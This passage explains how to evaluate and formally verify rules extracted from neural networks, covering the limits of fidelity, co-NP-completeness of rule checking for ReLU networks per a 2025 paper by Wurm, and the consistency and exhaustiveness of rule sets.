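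The average over shifted inputs can still mislead. Suppose we draw A and B uniformly between 0 and 1, and the extracted DNF treats values above 0.5 as present. The DNF then has a fidelity of 75% for both XOR networks, although it describes the mechanism of only one. It disagrees with the counting network only when A and B are on the same side of 0.5, and with the comparing network only when they are on opposite sides but less than 0.5 apart. Where the rules fail is therefore more informative than the overall percentage. Errors on fractional symptoms matter to someone studying the mechanism but not to a doctor, because such values never occur in yes/no records.

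### Formal verification

Tests on sampled inputs can miss rare exceptions. If a rule holds on 10,000 random inputs, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.03% of inputs, but an auditor of a safety-critical system may need to know that it never fails. *Formal verification* tries to prove that the rule holds for every possible input.

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper by Wurm, studies how hard such proofs are. A rule *applies* to a network if its conclusion about the output holds for every input that meets its condition. Wurm proves that deciding whether a rule applies is *co-NP-complete* for ReLU networks and for networks with 0/1 inputs. The result covers rules with thresholds on single features or on weighted sums, as well as M-of-N rules.

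A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a counterexample, such as one patient for whom the rule fails. A co-NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other problem in co-NP. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Confirming that a rule always holds may therefore require an enormous search.

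For a ReLU network, the search can go through the possible patterns of active and inactive units. Once we fix a pattern, the network is linear, and a standard algorithm can quickly check for a counterexample. But 30 ReLU units have up to 2³⁰ patterns, or about a billion, and each extra unit doubles the limit. Many patterns may be impossible in a given network, so the worst case is a poor guide to how long a typical check takes. If the network has 20 yes/no inputs, we can instead run it on all 1,048,576 combinations, however many units it has.

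A short rule can still be hard to verify. Wurm's proof for ReLU networks uses the rule that the output is below 1 whenever all inputs are between 0 and 1. The difficulty is in the network, which encodes a logic puzzle and outputs 1 only if the inputs solve it, so proving the rule means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

A rule also fails verification if it has even one exception among a billion inputs, so most sets of approximate rules will fail as a whole. It is often more useful to verify rules one at a time, or only over the range of inputs that matters.

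Wurm also examines two properties of rules that don't depend on a particular network. A set of rules is *consistent* if some network could obey all of them, and *exhaustive* if they allow at most one output for each input. "If fever, ill" and "if rash, well" are inconsistent, because they contradict each other for a patient with both symptoms. They also aren't exhaustive, because they don't cover a patient with neither symptom.

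Checking either property is co-NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as the problems above. Consistency is easy to check in one common case, where the inputs are 0 or 1, each condition is a single AND-term, and each conclusion is "ill" or "well". We compare every "ill" rule with every "well" rule, and two rules conflict unless one requires a symptom that the other excludes. Exhaustiveness remains hard even then, because a gap may appear only when we consider all the terms together. Rules that specify only that the output rises or falls with certain inputs are always consistent, because a network with a constant output satisfies them all. They are never exhaustive, because many different constants satisfy them.

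Rules can also determine only so much about networks with numerical inputs and outputs. Wurm proves that if a finite, consistent set of threshold or M-of-N rules is exhaustive for a ReLU network, the network's output must be constant. If the output varied, it would rise or fall steadily across some small region of inputs where each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. Shifting the outputs slightly within that region would produce a different network that obeys the same rules. A finite list of such rules therefore cannot fully determine a network that predicts, for example, a patient's blood pressure. It can determine every answer of a network with yes/no inputs and outputs, but the two XOR networks would both pass that verification.
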